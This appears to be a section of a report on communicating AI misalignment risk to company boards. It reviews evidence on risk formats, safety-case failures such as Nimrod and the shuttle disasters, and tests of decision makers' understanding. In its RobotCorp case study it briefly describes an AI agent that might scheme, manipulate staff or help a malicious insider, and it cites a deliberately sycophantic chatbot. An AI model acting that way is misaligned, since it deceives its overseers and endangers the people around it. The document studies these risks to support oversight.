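**A range** can show directors that the evidence doesn't settle whether a system meets their limit. For example, the limit might be a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and the developer's estimate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The directors can then refuse, ask for more safeguards or pay for better evidence. The developer should also give its best estimate and say how sure it is that the true risk lies within the range. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differed considerably in which parts of a range they thought most likely. Adding a best estimate made more of them see the middle as more likely than the ends, and simple graphics reduced the disagreement.

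**An upper bound** is often easier to defend than a best estimate. A developer may be unable to say whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million but have good reason to think it is below 1 in 1,000. This is enough for a decision if the board's limit is 1 in 1,000 or higher. The safety case should state the main assumption behind the bound, for example that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Otherwise the bound can create the same false reassurance as a precise estimate.

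A safety case should report the spread of expert estimates, because the method of combining them can greatly change the result. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 1 in 100,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 1,000. A developer could truthfully report either as "our experts' estimate". If it reports all ten, the board can ask the tenth expert what the others may have missed.

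Some methods also test the experts. In one developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer questions to which the organisers know the answers, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight. For misalignment, the questions could be about the results of upcoming tests or the number of incidents in the next quarter. Doing well on these would be some reason to trust an expert, though it wouldn't show that they could tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in a million.

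**A separate rating of the evidence** can accompany any of these estimates. If a developer reports "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000; weak evidence, mostly expert judgement", a board can see what the developer believes and how easily new evidence might change that belief. If the next report gives the same range but rates the evidence as moderate, the board can see that the developer has learned something even though its estimate hasn't changed.

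If the developer admits that even a wide numerical range would be arbitrary, the board has to decide whether to accept an unknown risk. That is harder than accepting a risk described as "low", but calling the risk unknown describes the board's position more accurately.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Developers may worry that a wide range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came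 from verbal statements, such as saying there was "some uncertainty" about a figure, and numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

How audiences respond to uncertainty seems to depend on its source. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges generally had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. A developer that publishes the range of its experts' estimates may therefore lose some trust. This may be appropriate, since a board probably should trust an estimate less when the experts behind it disagree by a factor of 1,000.

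Rating evidence can also lower trust, as Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. In two experiments, 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduced transmission of the virus. Those told the evidence was low quality trusted the information less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and thought eye protection was less effective. People who saw no rating responded much like those told the evidence was high quality.

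These participants were members of the public, and none was deciding whether to release an AI system. But if directors respond the same way, they will trust a guess as much as a well-tested estimate when the developer doesn't say how good its evidence is.

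## Which formats for presenting risk have been tested, and what did the tests find?

Boards usually see several risks together in a table, a chart or a coloured grid, and the layout affects what directors learn. Researchers have tested several layouts, mostly in medicine, and tables of plain numbers have done best. Risk matrices, which many boards use, have done poorly. In one British experiment, people who saw the usual matrix design got fewer than half of the comparisons between risks right.

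### Fact boxes

A drug facts box is a one-page table that compares what happens to people with and without a drug. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, which some patients take alongside an antidepressant. Out of every 100 patients, Abilify helped 11 more than a placebo did and caused akathisia, a severe restlessness, in 21 more. The drug's print advertisement contained neither figure.

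Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials of the box in 2009. In the first, 231 Americans saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was clearly better. With fact boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. In the second, participants had to identify how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. The magazine Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of people with the box got this right, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without it, 65% thought the benefit was at least ten times its actual size.

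The effects are large, but the standard advertisements left out the numbers. The trials therefore show that people do better when they have the facts, but they don't measure how much the table itself helps.

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) made the fairer comparison in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, giving 2,305 people in the UK the same information about antibiotics for ear infections or about flu vaccines, either in a fact box or as text. People with the box answered 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for those with the text. The box seemed to help at every level of education and numeracy. When participants answered from memory six weeks later, the scores were 30% and 28%, so a director who read a fact box weeks before a meeting would need to see it again there.

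Both research teams had some interest in the result. Schwartz and Woloshin were co-founders and shareholders of a related company, and McDowell worked at a German centre that publishes fact boxes. But Brick and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes a biased analysis less likely.

A later trial by Schwartz and Woloshin, with 2,944 Americans, is especially relevant to safety cases because it tested short explanations of why evidence is weak. One explanation covered surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as cholesterol that stand in for what patients care about. Among people who read it, 71% chose a drug that prevented heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who didn't. Another explanation, that little is known about the safety of new drugs, raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from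 34% to 53%. A score on an alignment benchmark is also a surrogate outcome, so a sentence explaining that might help a board too.

Another trial of the same size found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. This doesn't contradict the evidence that natural frequencies help people calculate with several figures, because people reading a fact box only have to find one.

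Simplifying the evidence can also remove information readers need. The boxes that Brick and colleagues used gave results "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" without stating how many people the researchers had studied. Of the 1,519 participants who left comments, about 8% seemed to think that 100 or 1,000 was the size of the study, and many complained that this was too small. A director could make the same mistake with "12 in every 1,000 tasks", so a developer should also state how many tasks it tested. The survey company also accidentally left out the sources, and some participants wrote that they couldn't judge the information without them.

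A short document doesn't help if it leaves out the numbers. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* describes a one-page patient leaflet proposed by the American drug regulator, the FDA. For their trial, the researchers made a second one-page version that added figures for the drug's risks and benefits.

### Summary-of-findings tables

Many reviews of medical studies now include a summary-of-findings table. According to *Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews*, each row can give an outcome, the risk with and without the treatment, the relative effect, the number of studies and participants, and a rating of confidence in the estimate. This format suits a safety case better than a fact box does because it separates the size of a risk from the strength of the evidence.

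Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman tested summary-of-findings tables in two small trials, reported in *Summary-of-Findings Tables in Cochrane Reviews Improved Understanding*. In the second, 33 people read a review with or without a table. Among those given the table, 93% correctly identified the risk without treatment and 87% the risk with treatment, compared with 44% and 11% of those without it. The table also cut the average time taken to find key information from four minutes to 90 seconds.

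*The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review of five trials, gives more detail. The 33 participants were staff of organisations within Cochrane, the network that produces the reviews, so they were not ordinary readers. When asked about the review authors' confidence, 87% answered correctly with the table and 67% without it, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

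The design of a table can greatly affect how well readers understand it. The review describes a trial by Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, in which health professionals, researchers and guideline developers saw either the existing table or a redesigned one. The new version raised the share of correct answers by more than 60 percentage points on two of seven questions, one about the difference between two risks and the other about the quality of the evidence and the treatment's effect. It made little or no difference on the other five. Even readers with technical training had apparently been missing basic facts in the existing table.

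In earlier user tests, readers were often unsure what the different numbers referred to (Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues, 2010, *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback*). This is the problem of the missing reference class again, and a neat table doesn't solve it. The designers' main difficulty was keeping the table simple without making it less precise.

The trial most like a board meeting was less encouraging. In 2010, Opiyo and colleagues sent documents to members of a Kenyan panel preparing national guidelines on newborn care. Members received them a month before their workshop, much as directors receive papers before a meeting, and answered questions on the first day. Adding summary tables to a full review did not improve their understanding. The odds of a correct answer were lower with the tables, though this could be due to chance. The researchers also analysed the policymakers separately,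 but there were too few to show whether the tables helped or harmed.

### Icon arrays and risk ladders

An icon array is a grid of small figures or circles, coloured to show how many people have each outcome. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* describes one for patients with a blocked neck artery. Each treatment has 100 icons, with blue for people who avoid both stroke and death, orange for those who survive a major stroke, and black for those who die. The numbers appear beside the grid.

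Icon arrays often help people understand and remember risks better than text alone does, according to *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*. But a systematic review that it cites found that bar graphs help too, and that neither format is clearly better. One clinical study found that people remembered exact numbers less well when an icon array accompanied them, though they remembered the general message equally well. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a randomised survey from 2025, an array of 100 human figures was the most popular of the formats compared and the one that participants most often read correctly.

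Adding an icon array to a good table may do little to improve understanding. Brick and colleagues mention a study in which people understood fact boxes equally well with and without icon arrays. More elaborate graphics also lack support, judging by the title of *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*.

Icon arrays are impractical for very small risks. A page of 1,000 icons can show a chance of 1 in 1,000, but a chance of 1 in 10 million would need 10,000 such pages, with only one icon coloured in the whole set. Icon arrays would suit a monitor's results better. If nine of a monitor's 109 alarms were real, a grid of 109 icons with those nine coloured would show at once that most of the alarms were false.

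For very small risks, a **risk ladder** seems more promising. It lists risks in order of size, so readers can compare an unfamiliar risk with ones they know. However, the risks on a ladder must involve similar harms. If a 1 in a million chance that one person dies shares a rung with a 1 in a million chance that an AI system kills 1,000 people, a director might think them equally serious, although the second implies 1,000 times as many expected deaths.

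*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* tested something similar to a ladder. Everyone saw the numerical risk of a side effect, and the researchers randomly added the label "very low risk", a comparison with deaths from road accidents or COVID-19, or both. But the trial measured whether people intended to be vaccinated. A reassuring comparison can change people's intentions without improving their understanding, so this kind of trial can't show which version a board should receive.

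### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each risk goes in a cell, and the cells are usually green, amber or red. Matrices are common in government, the armed forces and industry. The British government uses one in its National Risk Register, a public list of threats to the country. Matrices are popular partly because a director can take in twenty risks at a glance.

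A matrix can put risks in the wrong order. In an invented example, a company's matrix has four cells. A yearly chance above 50% counts as high, and so does damage above $50 million. A risk is red if both are high, amber if one is, and green if neither is.

| What an AI agent might do | Yearly chance | Damage | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a data centre | 15% | $60 million | Amber | $9 million |
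| Leak customer records | 35% | $40 million | Green | $14 million |
| Make faulty payments | 60% | $15 million | Amber | $9 million |

The only green risk is the largest of the three. A board that dealt with the amber risks first would always leave it until last, so choosing the order at random would work better.

One of the main criticisms in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. This pattern is common because companies that leave severe and likely risks unaddressed tend to fail.

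The matrix in the example separates red from green correctly, since every red risk has an expected loss above $25 million and no green risk does. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules a matrix must follow for its ranking to agree with the numbers. But even a matrix that separates red from green correctly can misrank the risks in between, where many of a board's difficult decisions are.

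A board may reasonably worry more about one loss of $60 million than its expected value suggests. The matrix doesn't reflect this worry either, since it rates both that loss and the faulty payments amber.

Matrices also hide large differences between risks in the same cell, which Cox calls "range compression". The lowest likelihood band in Britain's register was below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If a developer cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the risk would stay in the same cell. A board that saw only the matrix would conclude that the work had achieved nothing, and would have no warning if the risk later rose back to 1 in 1,000.

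*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This would work well for the company above, which knows its probabilities. It is harder to do for misalignment, where developers often have only rough judgements, but a matrix doesn't improve those judgements. The software company Wolters Kluwer suggests spending less time on whether to score a probability 3 or 4, and more on how an accident could happen and whether the controls would stop it. That seems like good advice for a board discussing misalignment.

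### How people read matrices

Cox's criticisms are mathematical. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understand matrices in practice, in two experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants read about imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as whether one risk's likelihood had fallen more than another's.

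In the first experiment, people given the usual matrix got an average of 7.6 questions right, and people given a short text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. A matrix with square cells did no better than the text. Only a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did significantly better, by about half a question. Most people could find the likelihood of a single risk in a matrix but had difficulty comparing risks.

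Part of the problem is that matrices often label the levels on each axis 1 to 5, even when each level is several times larger than the one before. Suppose each level is five times the previous one on both axes. A reader who multiplies the labels gets 6 for a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 3, and 5 for a risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5, even though the second risk is five times as large as the first.

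In the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues replaced the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. Some questions were about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which is easier to work out from the new labels, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

The labels seem to have mattered much more than the grid. People who saw the best matrix, which had the new labels, growing cells and definitions printed along its axes, averaged 11.1 correct answers. People who read a short text with the new labels and a separate key averaged 10.9. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without drawing a matrix, at least when comparing only one or two risks, as in this experiment, though a grid might help more with twenty.

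*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the researchers' own institute, the Winton Centre, presents the redesign as a success. The British government used the new cell shape in its 2020 register. The redesign is an improvement, but people still got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong. Directors might do somewhat better than the public, because participants who had used matrices before did comparatively well with the usual design. But that experience might also make an unfamiliar design harder for them at first.

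### Red, amber and green

Colours can affect which risks people choose to reduce. Suppose a company can afford only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent more harm but leave the risk it addresses rated red, while the second would move a different risk from red to amber. A board may prefer the second because it changes a colour.

Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) found signs in two randomised studies that colour coding can bias decisions about risk. According to the Winton Centre's leaflet, people's decisions were biased towards moving risks from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. The researchers are more cautious in their conclusion, quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*. They call the evidence preliminary and note that the effect did not appear consistently across levels of impact, but they still suggest leaving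 colours out when the aim is to inform people without bias.

A traffic-light rating keeps only the colour from a coloured matrix. In the example above, the rare disaster and the frequent nuisance would each get an amber light. The disaster requires a way to stop the agent before it does irreversible damage, while the nuisance requires routine checks on payments. A director who saw only "amber" couldn't tell which to ask for.

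Directors can disagree about the meaning of an undefined colour as much as they can about an undefined phrase. Even a defined colour doesn't show how close a risk is to a boundary, so a small change in risk can turn a light from amber to red, while a much larger change can leave it amber. There is also no colour for an unknown risk, and if amber is used, a director will probably read it as a medium risk.

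Colours are more useful when they stand for actions. Proto and colleagues suggest that colours may suit a matrix that shows when an organisation should reduce a risk. For example, red could mean that the company needs the board's approval to release a system. Directors would still need the estimate and the evidence to decide whether to approve the release.

### Understanding a format and liking it

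The study of prenatal screening tests showed that readers' opinions of a format can be a poor guide to how well they understand it. The table compares how well people understood three pairs of formats with what they thought of them.

| Formats compared | Correct answers | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Fact box or the same text | 80% or 70% | 3.7 or 3.5 out of 5 for engagement |
| Infographic or plain-language summary | 7 or 7 out of 10 | 33 or 22.5 out of 50 for reading experience |
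| Matrix labels of 1–625 or 1–5 | 10.4 or 7.6 out of 18 | 35% or 42% preferred them |

People understood the fact box better and found it more engaging. In a Croatian trial by Buljan and colleagues, 99 patient representatives liked the infographic much more than the summary but understood it no better. Doctors in the same trial also liked the infographic best but learned no more from it. In the matrix experiment, people made more mistakes with the more popular labels, although those who had used the new labels for a few minutes were about as likely to prefer the new labels as the popular ones.

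How much people trust a format is also a poor guide to how well they understand it. In the experiment by Brick and colleagues, people understood the fact box better than the text, but they trusted both equally and felt about equally well informed.

Better understanding also doesn't necessarily change decisions. Of the people who read the fact box, 63% would have recommended the treatment to a relative, compared with 61% of those who read the text. Both treatments had benefits and harms and neither choice was clearly right, so this result doesn't mean the fact box failed. The heartburn trial could measure better decisions only because one drug was objectively better. A decision about releasing an AI model usually has no objectively right answer, so a developer testing a report can more easily check whether directors understood it than whether they decided well.

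### Tests of information about AI

Several recent studies have tested ways to inform people about the risks of AI, mostly with chatbot users. The largest described here, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), involved 2,610 people who all talked to the same chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever a user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some people saw no label above the chat, while others saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI or a warning such as "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."

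The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A board could likewise read and believe a warning that "confidence in this estimate is low" and still rely on the estimate as much as it would have without the warning. This is a reason to show the weakness of the evidence in the estimate itself, for example by giving a wide range, as well as in a warning beside it.

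Two other studies mainly measured what people felt and noticed. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) showed people a series of cards about the risks of asking language models for health advice, and examined their trust and their confidence in their decisions. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warned people about problems in their own chatbot conversations, and compared their trust, concern and awareness of risk before and after they used it. Such measures can show that a warning had an effect, but lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the chatbot too much.

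Of these studies, *RiskRAG* (2025) comes closest to testing a developer's report. It compared a new kind of AI risk report with a standard model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. People who used AI at work read both and wrote an email based on each. They rated the new report as more reliable, clearer and better at putting the most important risks first. These ratings only show what readers thought of the report, however, and readers also thought well of the Croatian infographic, which did not improve their understanding.

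*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) tested an interactive picture of the risks of facial recognition against a more conventional dashboard. In the experiment, members of the public wrote emails to imagined regulators, but no actual regulators participated.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes earlier work on confusion matrices, which are tables that count a system's correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly ignored cases. Non-experts understood these tables significantly better when the researchers put the terms in context and added a flow chart showing the direction in which to read. In a safety case, a developer could add a similar chart to the counts of its monitor's real and false alarms.

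### Rare catastrophes and senior readers

None of these experiments tested a format for presenting the risk of a rare catastrophe when the evidence is weak. The fact boxes showed outcomes per 100 or 1,000 people, based on clinical trials. The matrices placed each flood risk in a definite cell. Sutherland and colleagues list how to present uncertainty as a question for future research.

Bradt (2019), in *An Experimental Analysis of 'Boosts' and 'Nudges'*, tested whether messages could make 331 people recruited online want more insurance against rare and very damaging floods. Two messages, one informative and one emotional, increased the amount people were willing to pay. Willingness to pay would be the wrong measure of success for a format meant for a board, because a format that always made directors more cautious would be as biased as one that always reassured them.

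None of the tests included company directors or AI regulators. The policymakers on the Kenyan panel were the closest group, but their results were too uncertain to be useful. Summary-of-findings tables still seem the best starting point for a safety case, because they show both the risk and the strength of the evidence. A developer that uses one should check what its directors learn from it, particularly about the strength of the evidence, since even Cochrane's staff showed no clear improvement in understanding that.

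## Do safety cases give their readers an accurate understanding?

A well-designed table can't help a board if the safety case behind it is wrong, or if the important part never reaches the board. Both kinds of failure have led to deaths in aviation and spaceflight. We know much less about how often safety cases give readers an accurate understanding, because few researchers have tested this.

### Nimrod

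On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and touched a very hot pipe in a compartment with no fire-suppression system. The Nimrod's safety case was about 18 months old. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, notes that it had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce.

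The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work on the actual safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence was responsible for accepting it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, explains in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that the fire hazard was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".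 BAE Systems apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) and accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures properly.

The project team had therefore heard that the work was complete, while people at BAE Systems knew that it was not. The handover hid the problem, but the team could still have found it by reading the reports. Anyone who saw only the "Tolerable" rating could not tell that there was a problem, because the rating looked the same as one based on a proper assessment.

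Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it seemed because much of it came from safer conditions than those of 2006. BAE's predecessor had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, crews had been flying more since the late 1990s, and the planes were getting old. An AI developer that relies on its experience with earlier models can make the same mistake.

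### Challenger and Columbia

The two space shuttle disasters involved briefings rather than safety cases, but the decision makers depended on them in much the same way.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed. All seven crew members died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objection.

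The discussion that evening also left out the flights without seal damage. People compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage, and saw that it had occurred in both cold and warm weather. Including all the flights would have shown that all four previous flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

For some time, NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers had put it at 1 in 100. At one meeting, Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers' answers ranged from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. The manager at first described how NASA judged reliability, and gave a figure of 1 in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed for one.

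In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to work out how bad the damage was. One slide in their briefing was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a manager could easily take as good news. The most important fact, that the foam was about 640 times as large as the pieces used in the tests (1,920 cubic inches compared with 3), was near the bottom. This difference made the tests weak evidence about the damage the foam could have done.

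A manager then summarised the briefing orally, telling the team in charge of the mission that the strike did not threaten the flight's safety. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers had known that the tests didn't cover such a large piece of foam, but the slide's title obscured this, and the oral summary made it even harder to notice. They had not known that the foam had made a fatal hole, so they could not have reported one even on a better slide. Managers had also turned down requests for photographs of the wing, which might have shown whether there was a hole.

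Before both disasters, managers in effect expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. A safety case is supposed to prevent this by making its writers prove that a system is safe. Those who wrote the Nimrod safety case had that duty too, but it did little good because almost everyone involved already believed the aircraft was safe.

### Do argument diagrams help?

These disasters can't show how often safety cases mislead people, because safety cases that work don't lead to inquiries. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety, and much of it relies on interviews with their users. They argue that researchers should compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed technical rules, because money spent on a safety case can't go to other safety work. In 2025, Habli and colleagues wrote that industries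 still adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, not because of conclusive evidence.

Many safety cases include a diagram, often in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, lines connect it to the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence is at the bottom. This should make it easier to see what evidence supports each claim, but a diagram can also make a weak argument look tidy. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about boxes that read "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a separate list of hazards. The situation described in the list may be much more complicated, but a busy director will probably read only the box. Haddon-Cave had also seen diagrams that were yards long, and thought their complexity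 gave people false comfort.

Readers may also interpret the same part of a diagram differently. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* examines the element that links a short phrase in the argument to details elsewhere. If a claim links to a document about operating conditions, for example, one reader might think the claim holds only under those conditions while another treats the document as background, so they would disagree about what the developer had promised.

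The most relevant experiments compared ways of presenting security risks, and their results are mixed. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports studies with 69 and 83 students, who answered questions using either tables or diagrams. Tables worked better for simple questions and for some complex ones. But Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi point out that the diagrams in experiments with students relied on icons. The boxes in a safety argument contain whole sentences, so they may be easier to understand than icons. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) found that people understood threat diagrams equally well whether the notes about risk were graphical or written, but took 23% less time per task with the graphical ones.

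These experiments tested how well people could find and understand information, which is easier than finding a flaw in an argument. The most serious flaw may be a danger the writers never thought of, which will not appear in a table or a diagram.

### Writing to persuade

People who write a safety case usually want somebody to approve the system, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that avoiding this bias when writing a safety case is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Haddon-Cave complained that people writing military safety cases argued that equipment was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. The software company BlackBerry QNX mentions "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation makes the problem worse, because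 the writer starts with the claim that the system is safe and then looks for support.

Some engineers doubt that confirmation bias is a particular problem for safety cases. In an email discussion, a critic compared the bias to the beliefs of turkeys that trust their farmer, and argued that even a turkey whose trust proves justified is biased. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that if the farmer means to keep the turkeys, they have learned correctly from experience. The critic's view seems more useful for safety cases, because a board has to decide before it knows whether the writers are right, so it needs to know how hard they looked for evidence that they were wrong.

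Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". He also agreed with researchers at the University of York that the main claim should be that "the risks are controlled", and that each case should list what still needs work. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably not have made the Nimrod team read the reports, but a list of unfinished work on the first page might have stopped them from accepting the job as complete.

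Another remedy is to include the strongest arguments against the conclusion. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method in which writers look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and record the doubts they can't resolve. BlackBerry QNX has traditionally prepared two arguments for its products, partly because the usual diagrams have few ways to express doubt. But writers may choose objections they can easily answer, so it is better if some objections come from people who would prefer to delay the release.

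Independent review can supply such objections, but only if reviewers examine the argument itself. QinetiQ was nominally independent of BAE Systems, but its approval added nothing because QinetiQ had not read the reports. Haddon-Cave found that audits of safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the right process, not whether the argument was sound. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports were more useful in this respect, because METR could agree that a risk was low and still explain why the argument for that conclusion was inadequate.

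### Testing the decision maker

A director can approve a sound, well-reviewed safety case without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is becoming more likely, because companies are making decisions faster and AI can write documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. The paper proposes that decision makers demonstrate their understanding before they decide.

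Under this method, the decision maker has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the company is considering it instead of an alternative. For each, they show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it, and revise it given new evidence.

They also keep a list of what they don't understand. For each gap, they note how much they do understand and whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap alone if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they must close it, give good reasons for trusting somebody else's understanding, or not make the decision.

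This is a realistic standard, since no chief executive can check every part of a safety case. It also shows where people are relying on trust. The Nimrod project team relied on BAE Systems and QinetiQ without checking whether either had done its job. If the team had had to write down why it trusted them, somebody might have asked whether QinetiQ had read the reports.

### A robotics company's coding agent

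Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places like car factories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The agent might write dangerous code by mistake, or because it is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims. The company wants a very low risk of injury and less than $10 million of damage from faulty code.

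Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the parts of safety experts and decision makers. They began with a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming. The safety case was a poor fit for RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google, where Google's staff and systems oversee the model, but RobotCorp would be buying the model without that oversight. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. A chief executive who knew only that Gemini 2.5 had a safety case could easily have missed both problems.

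The team therefore limited the agent to product development and added safeguards, including checks on its code before the code entered a product and physical protections in the robots. They also compared their argument with guidance on threats from human employees and found dangers they had missed, such as an agent that manipulates staff or helps a malicious employee get access to systems. In the end, they changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to keep paying for safeguards and evidence that might justify using it later.

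They then designed tests of the decision maker's understanding, including these:

| Ability | What the decision maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Work out how the agent could cause harm, with the safety case closed |
| Explain | Describe the system without notes to a colleague, who must then restate the dangers and safeguards |
| Predict | Say which claims would weaken if, for example, the people checking the code had half as much time |
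| Challenge | Find errors that an expert has planted in an analysis |
| Revise | State what evidence would change their recommendation |

Each member of the team wrote a statement about one of the four subjects. The member who wrote about the decision itself did not understand at all where the safety case's target of 1 in 10,000 came from, although the decision depended on it. Everyone could read the number, but the case did not explain why it was the right one. Another member didn't need to understand how Gemini 2.5 worked internally, because the decision depended only on how the model behaved.

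A third, who took the safety argument, felt uneasy because it seemed so complete, and warned that a good argument can make readers feel they understand it before they do. Planting errors in the argument is a good way to test whether readers understand it, because a reader who has only found it convincing will probably miss them.

Barrett and colleagues have designed these tests but not yet given them to anyone, so they don't know whether the method works with real decision makers. The trial was also easier than a real decision would be. The team members had spent weeks on the safety case, while a director might have a few days. They divided the four subjects among themselves, but a real decision maker would have to understand all of them. And deciding to use the agent could put people in danger, while deciding to keep investing does not.

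It is also unclear who should judge the answers. The decision makers would mark some of the tests themselves, so those tests won't catch misunderstandings they are unaware of. In a large company, a chief executive might rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify trust that passes through so many people. Executives may also be reluctant to list what they don't understand if a court could read the list after an accident.

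### Teach-back

Doctors and nurses already use a simpler test called "teach-back". They explain something, ask the patient to repeat it in their own words, correct any mistakes, and ask again. RobotCorp's test is similar, except that the decision maker explains the system to a colleague, who has to repeat it.

Teach-back seems to improve understanding, but not always by much. Griffey and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned emergency patients with limited health literacy to teach-back or ordinary discharge instructions. The teach-back group better understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up care. They did not feel that they understood more, so asking them "Is that clear?" would not have revealed the benefit. In Fink and colleagues' (2010) trial of 575 surgical patients, those who repeated back what they had heard scored 71% on a test of understanding, compared with 68% for the others.

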